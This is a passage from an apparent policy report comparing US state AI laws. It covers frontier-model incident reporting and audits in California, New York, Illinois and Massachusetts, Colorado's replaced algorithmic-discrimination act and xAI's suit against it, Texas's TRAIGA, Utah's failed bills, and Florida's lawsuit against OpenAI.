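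Illinois's audit addresses ARI's complaint that SB 53 lacks verification, although the company's right to redact weakens it. The audit doesn't test whether a company's commitments are adequate, so a company whose framework promises very little could pass easily while its models remained dangerous. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection that checks the brake lights and wipers.

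Other states are preparing for audits without requiring them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* reports that Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state might license auditors. California's AB 1405 bars unregistered firms from offering or conducting AI audits. Since several of the largest laboratories are in California, a firm hired to meet Illinois's audit requirement may well have to register in California.

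### A worked example: stolen weights

Suppose that at 9 a.m. on Monday, February 1, 2027, a large frontier developer discovers that an intruder has copied the weights of a model it offers nationwide. Anyone with the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. As far as the company knows, nobody has been hurt yet.

The developer doesn't have to file an incident report with any of the three states that Monday, because all three laws treat theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The company may have promised in its own framework to notify officials of a theft, and breaking that promise would violate the law, but no statute requires that promise. A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would count unauthorized access to weights as an incident even without harm, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*.

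At 2 p.m. on Tuesday, the company learns that the thieves used the model to attack a hospital's computers and that a patient suffered injuries as a result. It now has good reason to believe that a critical safety incident has occurred, and the clocks start:

| State | Who receives the report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Office of Emergency Services | Discovering the incident | Wednesday, February 17 |
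| New York | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Determining that an incident occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | Friday, February 5, 2 p.m. |
| Illinois | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Friday, February 5, 2 p.m. |

If the company also discovers at 2 p.m. on Tuesday that the attacks are continuing and could kill someone, it has 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority. All three laws have this rule, and none requires the authority to be a state agency. One call to the FBI might therefore satisfy the rule in all three states, but a careful company would still file each state's ordinary report.

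New York's double trigger leaves some room for argument about when its 72 hours begin. Suppose the company's investigators don't confirm the link between the theft and the injury until 10 a.m. on Friday. Its lawyers might claim that the 72 hours run from that determination, which would move the deadline to 10 a.m. on Monday. Illinois's law has no such alternative starting point. The company can avoid the question by reporting to both states by Friday afternoon, and both allow it to amend the report later. The first report can be short. It needs the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description, and New York's form also includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of the model.

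None of the three laws ensures that officials hear of a stolen model before the thieves use it, when officials could help most by warning likely targets. This gap matters more than the difference between a three-day and a fifteen-day reporting deadline. New York and Illinois have copied the narrow definition that kept OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face outside SB 53's reporting rule. If only California widened its definition, developers would still have no duty to report such an event to New York or Illinois.

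### Massachusetts and the states without a law

Massachusetts may go beyond compliance audits. In July 2026, its Senate added frontier AI rules to an economic development bill. The rules would require an annual audit much like Illinois's and a separate, independent evaluation of the models themselves at least every 120 days.

The Massachusetts Senate's amendment, *Senate No. 3224* (2026), would make large developers publish a risk report and update it at least every 180 days. The report would cover released models and any materially more capable internal models, with enough evidence for a reasonable reader to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. Outside evaluators would then independently assess each type of catastrophic risk, including how far the models could automate AI research, and say whether they disagreed with the company. They would have access to the company's most capable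 models and could ask the company questions. The evaluators would publish their findings, with limited redactions, within 30 days of delivering them, whereas in Illinois the company publishes the auditor's report.

The proposal also addresses the conflict of interest that arises when companies pay their own evaluators. Evaluators would have to certify their independence and sources of funding to the attorney general. The attorney general would set qualification standards, explore licensing and, if the legislature appropriated the money, provide or arrange public or pooled funding. The attorney general could also publish ratings. Ryan notes that the state couldn't use the findings to halt AI development, so an alarming report would have an effect mainly through publicity.

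Developers disagree about the plan. Anthropic called it "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to Ryan, while The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Google and OpenAI disagree with Anthropic. OpenAI argues that frequent reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the risks legislators fear. Fowler extended the car comparison and said the evaluations would be like taking an engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI's objection deserves some weight, since defenders need new tools quickly. But the amendment schedules evaluations without making releases wait for them, so the delay would come mostly from staff time and from companies choosing to be cautious.

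The Massachusetts House passed its version of the bill 148–2 on July 8 without any frontier AI provisions, and negotiators from the two chambers have been trying to reconcile their versions since July 30 (Mendelsohn 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). As of December 3, they had not finished. If both chambers don't pass an agreed text by January 5, 2027, the bill dies with the session. Governor Maura Healey would also have to accept the AI provisions, which she left out of her original economic development proposal.

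Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, the best-known frontier bill to fail. In February 2026, Utah considered a bill inspired by the California and New York laws, according to Bloomberg Government. But in October, AEI still counted only three states with frontier laws, so Utah had not joined them.

### One standard or three?

The three laws overlap enough that a company can start with one compliance program. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as using the same core template, and DLA Piper (2026) finds their scope and substance very similar apart from the audits. The remaining differences are fairly easy to list:

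| Subject | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Ordinary incident report | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Registration | None | At least every two years | At least every year |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
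| Maximum main penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| Use of equivalent federal rules | For incident reports | For incident reports, with copies to the state | For the act's duties more generally, if the federal rules also require audits |

Levi and colleagues nevertheless call the laws an "emerging patchwork", and OpenAI's Fowler told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." But Fowler was complaining about Massachusetts, and OpenAI wants other states to follow Illinois. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the existing laws are already unworkable together.

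The differences mostly add duties that don't conflict with one another. A company that writes one framework detailed enough for New York, reports every incident within 72 hours and hires an auditor for Illinois will also meet most of California's requirements. It still has to deal with four state offices, two registration systems and two sets of fees, but this is a small burden for a business with more than $500 million in revenue. Smaller frontier developers are exempt from the registration, the audit and the main penalties, but they must still report incidents.

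Companies have more reason to worry about duplicate enforcement. A large developer that hides one incident could face a lawsuit in each state, with maximum penalties totaling $3 million for a first offense and $7 million for a repeat, though even $7 million is at most 1.4% of the company's annual revenue. The attorneys general might also disagree about what identical wording requires, such as how much detail a framework needs.

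As the laws are now written, the convergence argument is stronger than the complaint. The three laws set essentially the same disclosure standard with different paperwork, and Illinois adds an audit that in practice applies to every large developer operating there. In a February Bloomberg Government article, three executives at Trustible, an AI governance company, predicted that more states would adopt the framework wholesale. Illinois soon adopted most of it but also added something new, and the Massachusetts Senate has since tried to add more.

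This pattern could make the standard less stable. New York's office can add reporting requirements by rule, and California's officials have proposed compulsory testing and emergency shutdowns. If one state required testing before a model's release and another could order the model withdrawn, a company could no longer comply everywhere just by filing faster, more detailed reports. The strictest state would then influence which models the rest of the country could use.

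## Colorado: a broad law on AI decisions, sued and replaced

The three frontier laws deal with catastrophes and apply to a handful of companies. Colorado's SB 24-205, enacted earlier, in May 2024, addressed the more ordinary risk that software used to help choose among borrowers, job applicants or tenants may treat some groups worse than others. Workforce Bulletin's *Colorado’s Historic SB 24-205 Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with AI* describes Colorado as the first state to broadly restrict private companies' use of AI. Two years after passing the law, and before anyone had enforced it, the legislature replaced it with a much lighter act, SB 26-189.

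### What the 2024 act would have required

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied to "high-risk" AI systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it significantly affected a Colorado resident's access to, or terms for, education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The act applied even if a human made the final choice, as long as the AI's output assisted the decision and could have changed it.

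The act defined algorithmic discrimination as occurring when the use of an AI system results in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic, such as race, age or disability. Differential treatment means treating someone worse because of the characteristic itself, as a lender would by deducting points for an applicant's religion. "Impact" refers to what lawyers call disparate impact, in which a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a much greater disadvantage without adequate justification, even if nobody intended it. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black workers than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to the work.

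An AI system can easily have a disparate impact by accident. Suppose a lending model uses applicants' postal codes but not their race. Among people with equally good repayment records, it approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants. The postal code is probably acting as a stand-in for race. A court would still ask whether the lender had a legitimate need to use postal codes.

The act required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A company that carried out the specific duties listed in the act was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption.

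Most of the specific duties fell on deployers. They had to run a risk-management program that was reasonable when judged against a recognized standard, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They also had to complete an impact assessment at least once a year and within 90 days after any substantial modification to the system became available. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyze the risk of discrimination, list steps to reduce it, and explain how the company monitored the system in use. Deployers with fewer than 50 full-time employees were exempt from these duties if they met certain conditions, such as not training the system on their own data.

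Companies didn't have to file their assessments, but the attorney general could demand them. A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general. A developer that learned of such discrimination through its own testing or a credible report from a deployer had 90 days to warn the attorney general and all known deployers.

These reports and the range of fields covered made SB 24-205 a broad mandate. It could also apply to general-purpose chatbots. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which challenged the act, xAI states that its chatbot Grok counts as high-risk because customers can use it to screen résumés or help process mortgages, and puts the penalty at $20,000 per violation.

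### From signature to replacement

Governor Jared Polis signed the act on May 17, 2024, but urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. According to the letters that xAI cites, he worried about the effect on Colorado's technology industry and about a patchwork of state rules. A month later, he promised revisions in a joint statement with Attorney General Phil Weiser and the bill's sponsor, state senator Robert Rodriguez.

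BSA (2024), a trade group for software companies, proposed specific edits to the act in a copy dated December 18, 2024, which is on the legislature's website. Legislators reached no agreement in the 2025 session. In May 2025, Polis, Weiser, the mayor of Denver and three of Colorado's members of Congress asked them to delay the act until January 2027. That August, Weiser called the act "really problematic", and Polis summoned a special session partly to fix it. Legislators could agree only on a new effective date, June 30, 2026, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

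A working group on AI policy then drafted a replacement. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes a plan that resembled the final law, with rules from the attorney general, a requirement to keep records for three years, and notices that could vary between fields such as lending and employment. In March 2026, Rodriguez said the group "kept the framework" and was trying to preserve the important parts of the policy, according to Rocky Mountain Voice, a regional news outlet.

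Legislators introduced SB 26-189 on May 1, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that the bill had broad bipartisan support. Rodriguez sponsored this bill too.

The new act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its text appears to delay the repeal of the old act, SB 24-205, until the same day. The old act may therefore technically have been in force since June 30, 2026. This has had no practical effect, because a court order bars enforcement and Weiser said he wouldn't enforce the old law over the summer, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* notes.

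### Which duties disappeared

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. It drops the term "algorithmic discrimination" altogether. The two acts compare as follows:

| Duty or right | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | None |
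| Risk-management program | Deployers | None |
| Impact assessment | At least every year | None |
| Yearly check for discrimination | Deployers | None |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | None |
| Public statement on systems and their risks | Developers and deployers | None |
| Developer's documentation for deployers | Includes testing for discrimination | Covers uses, training data, limitations and instructions |
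| Notice before a decision | Directly to the consumer where possible | A prominent link or posting is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Principal reasons, the AI's contribution, and the data's type and source | The decision and the AI's role, within 30 days; more on request |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | "To the extent commercially reasonable" |
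| Who enforces it | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |

SB 26-189 removed the duties that would have made companies look for discrimination and tell the state what they found. The rights that remain mostly help individuals after a bad decision. The law still covers seven of the original eight fields, all except legal services, but it isn't a broad mandate because it requires no regular reports to a public body.

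The new act also applies to fewer systems. SB 24-205 covered systems whose output could have changed the outcome of a decision, but now the output must actually affect the outcome. A general-purpose chatbot is exempt if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids that use. Hospitals and other organizations covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most of the act, except when they make employment decisions.

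Under SB 26-189, developers and deployers can still be held liable for violating Colorado's existing anti-discrimination laws, with fault divided according to each one's share of responsibility. The law also voids contracts in which one company agrees to cover another's liability for that other company's own discriminatory use of the technology (Holland & Knight, 2026). A software vendor with strong bargaining power therefore can't pass all the risk to its customers.

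The replacement is stricter in a few respects. The old act set no deadline for explaining an adverse decision, and it exempted banks that regulators already examined under equivalent AI rules. The new one sets a deadline and has no such exemption. It also specifies that a human reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not simply default to the system's output.

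Enforcement will probably be light at first. Until 2030, the attorney general must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. For the first fiscal year, the legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the work would take less than half of one full-time job.

### A refused loan under both acts

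Suppose Elena, who lives in Denver, applies online for a $15,000 car loan. The lender isn't a bank and has 200 employees. A scoring model it licenses from another company gives her a low score, partly because her credit file includes someone else's unpaid debt. The lender denies her the loan on March 1, 2027.

If SB 24-205 were in force, the lender would have to tell Elena before the decision that it was using AI. After refusing her, it would have to give her the main reasons, including how and to what degree the score contributed, and the sources of the data. She could correct the false debt and appeal, and a human would review the case if technically feasible. The lender would also have to check the model every year. If it discovered that the model was unlawfully rejecting people of Elena's ethnicity, it would have 90 days to notify the attorney general, who could then investigate on behalf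 of everyone affected.

Under SB 26-189, Elena may get her first notice from a link near the application form. By March 31, the lender must describe the decision and the score's role in plain language. It must also explain how to ask for details such as the model's name, its developer and the kinds of data used. The act doesn't expressly require the lender to give its principal reasons, but federal credit law already makes lenders give specific reasons or tell applicants they can ask for them. The lender can use one notice if it meets both sets of requirements. Federal law gives rejected job applicants no comparable general right to reasons, so this change could matter more in hiring.

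Elena can still have the false debt corrected and ask a person to reconsider. The lender might reply that reviewing every refused car loan by hand isn't commercially reasonable. The attorney general's rules will help determine when that excuse is valid. Byte Back (2026), a law blog, reports that the August draft of those rules included detailed standards for human review.

The two acts could well produce the same result, then, if Elena's file contains an error. They differ more if her file is accurate but the model systematically undervalues applicants like her. Elena sees only her own refusal, and SB 26-189 doesn't require the lender to compare it with its decisions on other applicants.

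### xAI's lawsuit and the federal intervention

On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Weiser in federal court to stop him from enforcing SB 24-205. The Justice Department intervened in support of xAI on April 24. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 lets the federal government intervene in equal protection cases that the U.S. attorney general certifies as important to the public, and Colorado didn't oppose the intervention, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026) links the intervention to a wider administration campaign that includes the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force. According to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*, this appears to be the first federal attempt to invalidate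 a state AI law since the president's order of December 2025.

The federal case rests on the Fourteenth Amendment's Equal Protection Clause, which limits a state's power to treat people differently by race or sex. The Justice Department (2026) first objects that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact. Its complaint argues that if a company's algorithm happened to disadvantage minorities, the company would have to adjust it in their favor. In hiring or college admissions, where places are limited, that would make the algorithm less favorable to others (PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI’s fight against Colorado’s AI bias law*).

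This argument has some merit. A company has to compare its results by race to know whether they differ, and the quickest way to close a gap may be to adjust scores by group, which is itself legally risky. But SB 24-205 required reasonable care rather than equal results. A lender could stop using postal codes, or find a better predictor of repayment, without considering any applicant's race. Federal law has also imposed disparate-impact liability on employers for decades, and the Supreme Court has never held that such liability is unconstitutional.

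The second objection, which xAI shares, is that the act's definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted discrimination that served to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The exemption was narrower, covering AI used solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool" for those purposes. An employer could have used AI to advertise a job more widely, but the wording doesn't clearly let it prefer one applicant over another once both had applied. The act permitted such outreach but didn't require it. Still, outreach that targets people by race could raise constitutional questions, so the claim wasn't frivolous.

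xAI makes three other kinds of argument:

- **Free speech:** The company says the act would force Grok to repeat Colorado's views on subjects such as racial justice. This seems far-fetched, because the duties concerned AI output that feeds into decisions about particular people, not a chatbot's general political answers. The objection to compulsory statements about discrimination risks is more serious.
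- **Interstate commerce:** xAI has no offices in Colorado and argues that the act would regulate conduct in other states whenever it affected a Colorado resident. But the act covered only developers doing business in Colorado, and the Supreme Court's decision in the California pork case makes this argument difficult.
- **Vagueness:** The complaint says that terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" are too unclear. The act defined the first at length but left the second undefined.

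Colorado's response to these claims was due on June 12, but the parties agreed to pause the case, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on April 27. The docket, last updated on November 16, shows no answer from the state and no ruling.

The pause also covers the replacement act, SB 26-189. The order bars Weiser from starting an investigation or enforcement action over violations of SB 24-205, or of any replacement enacted in the same session, that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI must request that injunction within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. If the state adopted them on December 15, 2026, xAI would have until January 12, 2027. If the court then ruled on April 1, the attorney general couldn't act on violations that occurred through April 15. The order's wording doesn't limit this protection to xAI, so SB 26-189 can take effect on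 January 1 and still be unenforceable for months.

xAI may also have to file a new complaint, and it has less to attack. SB 26-189 contains neither the definition of algorithmic discrimination nor the diversity exemption, the targets of both federal objections. Grok could even fall outside the new act if xAI doesn't offer it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids them. An objection to the remaining disclosures could survive, but it would be a smaller case.

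The rules were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least 12 months between the final rules and any duty to comply. Weiser's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups also sought changes. EPIC, a privacy organization, and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still gave January 1 as the start date in *A view from DC*.

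### Why Colorado retreated

Colorado decided to rewrite the act before the lawsuit, so the suit can't be the reason. Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez promised changes in June 2024, almost two years before xAI sued. The state delayed the act in August 2025, before the president's order on state AI laws, and the working group published its framework before xAI filed its suit.

Industry pressure and a governor who largely agreed with it are the better explanation. Businesses had criticized the act's broad risk-management duties and impact assessments, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology*, and SB 26-189 removed these requirements, among others. The officials who asked for a delay in May 2025 said they feared driving companies away. They were Democrats, so the dispute wasn't simply partisan.

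Cost was central to these complaints, but there is little evidence of how high it would have been. The act never took effect, so nobody could measure what its assessments cost or how much discrimination they prevented. In October 2026, Crenshaw complained that the state had still not published a quantitative estimate for the much lighter replacement.

Federal pressure may have affected the timing and some of the content. The working group published its framework after the December 2025 order, and legislators introduced the bill a week after the Justice Department intervened. But the session was almost over and the old act was due to take effect on June 30, so legislators had reason to hurry anyway. The litigation's clearest effect has been to suspend enforcement of both acts.

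Similar bills failed elsewhere before the federal campaign began. Virginia's legislature passed HB 2094, which would also have imposed duties on developers and deployers of high-risk AI, but Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it in March 2025. In Connecticut, a comparable bill passed the state senate in 2024 but died in the house after Governor Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed it. In Colorado, Virginia and Connecticut, a governor worried about the effects on business was a major obstacle, regardless of party.

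Colorado still mandates some reporting, since its 2026 chatbot law requires annual reports to the attorney general. California regulates automated decisions through rules under its existing consumer privacy law. Those rules also start on January 1, 2027, and Zweifel-Keegan notes that many systems may fall outside them because the privacy law covers only certain businesses.

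## Texas, Utah and Florida: narrow statutes and lawsuits under existing law

In December 2024, seven months after Colorado's governor signed SB 24-205, Texas state representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed a similar bill, *H.B. No. 1709*, which would have required companies to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI. In June 2025, Texas instead adopted the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which mainly bans AI built or used for a short list of harmful purposes. Broader bills also failed in Utah and Florida. Republicans control all three states, which have placed few duties on AI providers apart from age-check laws in Texas and Utah. But their attorneys general can still sue under older consumer protection laws, as Florida's did in 2026.

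### How Texas narrowed its bill

HB 1709 covered more kinds of decisions than Colorado's act, including prison sentences, utilities and transportation. Its test for a high-risk system was harder to meet, because the AI had to count for more than any other factor in the decision. Bloomberg Government's *Overbroad Texas AI Bill Threatens Innovation and Economic Growth* (2025), an opinion article, still warned that it would be the strictest state AI law in the country.

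Legislators kept the name and dropped most of the duties. The final text, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, differs from the first draft as follows:

| Subject | HB 1709, as filed | HB 149, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Reasonable care against foreseeable risks | Ban on intentional discrimination only |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | None |
| Risk-management policy | Required before deployment | None, but following a recognized framework can help a company's defense |
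| System that breaks the rules | Company must withdraw, disable, recall or suspend it | Company has 60 days after a notice to fix the violation |
| Informing the attorney general | Developers must report certain known risks in writing | Only in answer to a demand |
| Notice that a consumer is dealing with AI | High-risk systems | Government agencies and health care providers |
| Small businesses | Exempt | Covered |

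The Texas Senate passed HB 149 (TRAIGA) by 31–0, and the House accepted the Senate's changes by 121–17. Congress was then considering a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In his June 22, 2025, signing message, Governor Greg Abbott wrote that he was signing the bill because "it is unclear what federal law may ultimately say". He told state agencies to protect Texas's federal funding if Congress blocked enforcement. The moratorium failed, and the law took effect on January 1, 2026.

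### What the attorney general has to prove

TRAIGA's main bans apply to private companies and depend on what the company intended. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system:

- in a way that intentionally aims to encourage suicide, violence or crime
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as people of a particular race or age
- with the sole intent of violating people's constitutional rights

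The law also bans developing or distributing AI with the sole intent of producing child sexual abuse material or illegal sexual deepfakes. It prohibits chatbots designed to hold sexual conversations while posing as children. Government agencies face extra limits, including a ban on certain kinds of social scoring.

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to agree with its users, and the chatbot encourages a depressed teenager's suicidal thoughts. The developer may have been careless, but it hasn't violated TRAIGA unless it intended that result. The deepfake ban requires "sole intent," which is even harder to prove. A general image generator has many lawful uses, so its developer could probably avoid liability under the ban even if some customers used it only to make banned deepfakes.

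The law also specifies that disparate impact, which Colorado's 2024 act covered, is not enough by itself to prove intent to discriminate. Other civil rights laws could still apply.

Some of TRAIGA's provisions fit HB 1709 better than the final law and are probably left over from that earlier approach. TRAIGA presumes that a company "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", but nothing else in the chapter requires reasonable care. It also protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing. That protection makes sense for accidental discrimination, but a company that deliberately built a harmful system would usually already know about the violation.

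### Answering a demand and filing reports

Only the attorney general can sue under TRAIGA. The law gave him until September 1, 2026, to set up a web page for complaints. After receiving a complaint, he can issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to provide information. The demand can cover a system's purpose, training data, inputs, outputs, known limitations and safeguards, along with any other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation.

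Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, point out that a single unsworn complaint is enough. Complaints will probably be plentiful. The Texas Attorney General's separate page for privacy complaints, opened in July 2024, drew more than 2,000 in about a year.

Under this power, a company sends Texas nothing until the state demands it, whereas a large frontier developer must send California summaries of its internal risk assessments every three months, even if nobody has complained. TRAIGA also doesn't require companies to keep records, as the legal publication Best Lawyers notes, so a company that never measured a risk may have little to hand over.

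Suppose a large landlord in Houston uses screening software that rejects disabled applicants much more often than others with similar finances. Under HB 1709, the landlord would have had to assess the software every year if it was the most heavily weighted factor in the decision. A developer that knew about the risk of discrimination would have had to inform the attorney general in writing. Under TRAIGA, neither company has to look for the problem. If a rejected applicant complains, the attorney general can ask how the software works and what its developer measured. The answers might reveal the disparity, but he would still need to prove intent to win under this law.

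If he finds a violation, he must notify the company and wait 60 days before suing. If he sent the notice on January 11, 2027, for example, he couldn't sue until March 12. If by then the company had fixed the violation, documented the fix in a written statement and changed its policies to prevent another, he couldn't sue over that violation at all.

The penalty for a violation is $10,000 to $12,000 if the company could have fixed it and $80,000 to $200,000 if it couldn't. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day, or up to $1.2 million over 30 days. Ferraro and Saber expect many companies to be investigated under the law but few to be punished, which seems right given the intent requirement and the defenses.

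TRAIGA's sandbox lets companies test an AI system without some of the usual licenses and rules for up to 36 months, or longer with good cause. Participants must report every quarter on the system's performance, risks and user feedback, and the law's main bans still apply to them. Joining is voluntary, so the state gets this information only from companies that want an exemption. TRAIGA covers nearly every kind of AI, but it isn't a broad mandate, because it imposes no general duty on companies to monitor users or report to the state.

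### Utah's disclosure law and the bills that failed

Utah acted earlier than Texas and required less. *AI Governance in the States* (Xikis, 2026) describes Utah's AI Policy Act of 2024 as a disclosure law. A business using generative AI had to disclose this if a customer asked, and people in licensed occupations had to disclose it at the start of an interaction. The act also created a state office that runs a regulatory sandbox.

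In 2025, SB 226 narrowed these duties. A customer's question must now be clear and unambiguous to require disclosure, and licensed professionals must disclose their use of AI unprompted only in high-risk interactions. A clinic's chatbot that gives opening hours therefore needs to disclose that it is AI only if a patient asks, but one that takes a patient's medical history and recommends a drug must do so without being asked. SB 332 extended the act's expiry date from May 2025 to July 2027. Governor Spencer Cox defended the state's approach as one that doesn't tell companies how to develop their models, according to KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*.

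Utah state representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, tried to go further in 2026 with HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, report incidents and protect employees who raised concerns. Utah would have been the first Republican-led state with a law like California's and New York's. A House committee approved the bill unanimously, according to the law firm Mintz (2026).

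On February 12, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of Utah's senate. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), said the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and called it "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gave no legal reason. A source told Axios that officials had also spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, without suggesting any change that would make it acceptable.

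The letter had no legal force, but the bill never reached a vote on the House floor before the session ended on March 6. House Speaker Mike Schultz said legislators would keep studying the proposal and that he understood the administration's concerns (UPR, 2026). The bill most likely failed because the White House opposed it, given the earlier unanimous vote, but some Utah Republicans disliked it anyway. State senator Daniel McCay told The Journal that he was "very skeptical of anyone trying to scare society into regulations".

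Fiefia's other bill, HB 438, dealt with chatbots and included hourly break reminders for minors. It passed one chamber, but the Future of Privacy Forum had listed it as inactive by March 18. The White House letter concerned only HB 286, so it doesn't explain why HB 438 failed.

*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew HB 286 but plans to reintroduce it in the coming session. Utah legislators are also considering mandatory audits and how to prevent auditors' conflicts of interest.

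### Florida's governor loses and its attorney general sues

In Florida, the push for broader rules came from the governor. In December 2025, Ron DeSantis proposed an "AI bill of rights" with parental controls on chatbots, notices that a user is talking to AI, and a ban on AI posing as a licensed therapist. The proposal would have let parents read their children's conversations and receive alerts about worrying behavior, which would in effect have required companies to monitor those conversations.

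The Florida Senate passed a version of the plan, SB 482, with the governor's support, but House leaders opposed the bill and the House didn't take it up. House Speaker Daniel Perez preferred to leave AI regulation to the federal government, as did President Trump. Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* quotes Brad Carson, head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asking whether Republicans at such "choke points" would be intimidated.

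Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, could sue under existing law. Every state has a consumer protection law against deceptive business practices, and most also forbid unfair ones. To prove deception, the state generally has to show that a company's claims were likely to mislead reasonable customers, but not that the company meant to mislead them. An attorney general who couldn't prove that a chatbot's developer intended to encourage suicide, as TRAIGA requires, might still win by proving that the company misrepresented the product's safety.

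States had already begun using these laws against AI companies. In January 2026, Kentucky became the first state to sue Character.AI, a companion chatbot company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* (2026). The state relied on privacy law and the law on unfair and deceptive practices. Texas can also sue AI companies without relying on TRAIGA. Its consumer protection statute lets the attorney general issue investigative demands and obtain sworn testimony before suing, according to Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026).

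The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in state court on June 1, names five OpenAI companies and chief executive Sam Altman as defendants. It accuses them of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while knowing it was dangerous, and of collecting children's data without parental oversight. It also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with public health or safety. Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the state also alleges negligence and violations of product liability law.

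The complaint objects to Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket", but courts often treat such boasts as sales talk that no reasonable customer takes literally. OpenAI's assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers are stronger evidence of deception because they are more specific and the state can test them against what the product did.

Florida explicitly said it was making no claims under federal law. OpenAI still tried to keep the case out of state court, but a federal judge sent it back, according to *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (Dickerson, September 2026).

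On September 28, in what appears to be the latest step in the case, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case continues. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that the injunction would keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state also wants limits on the chatbot's use of first-person language and its attempts to prolong conversations. The state argues in its motion that OpenAI's own leaders have endorsed such restraint: "They have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

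### Eight more states

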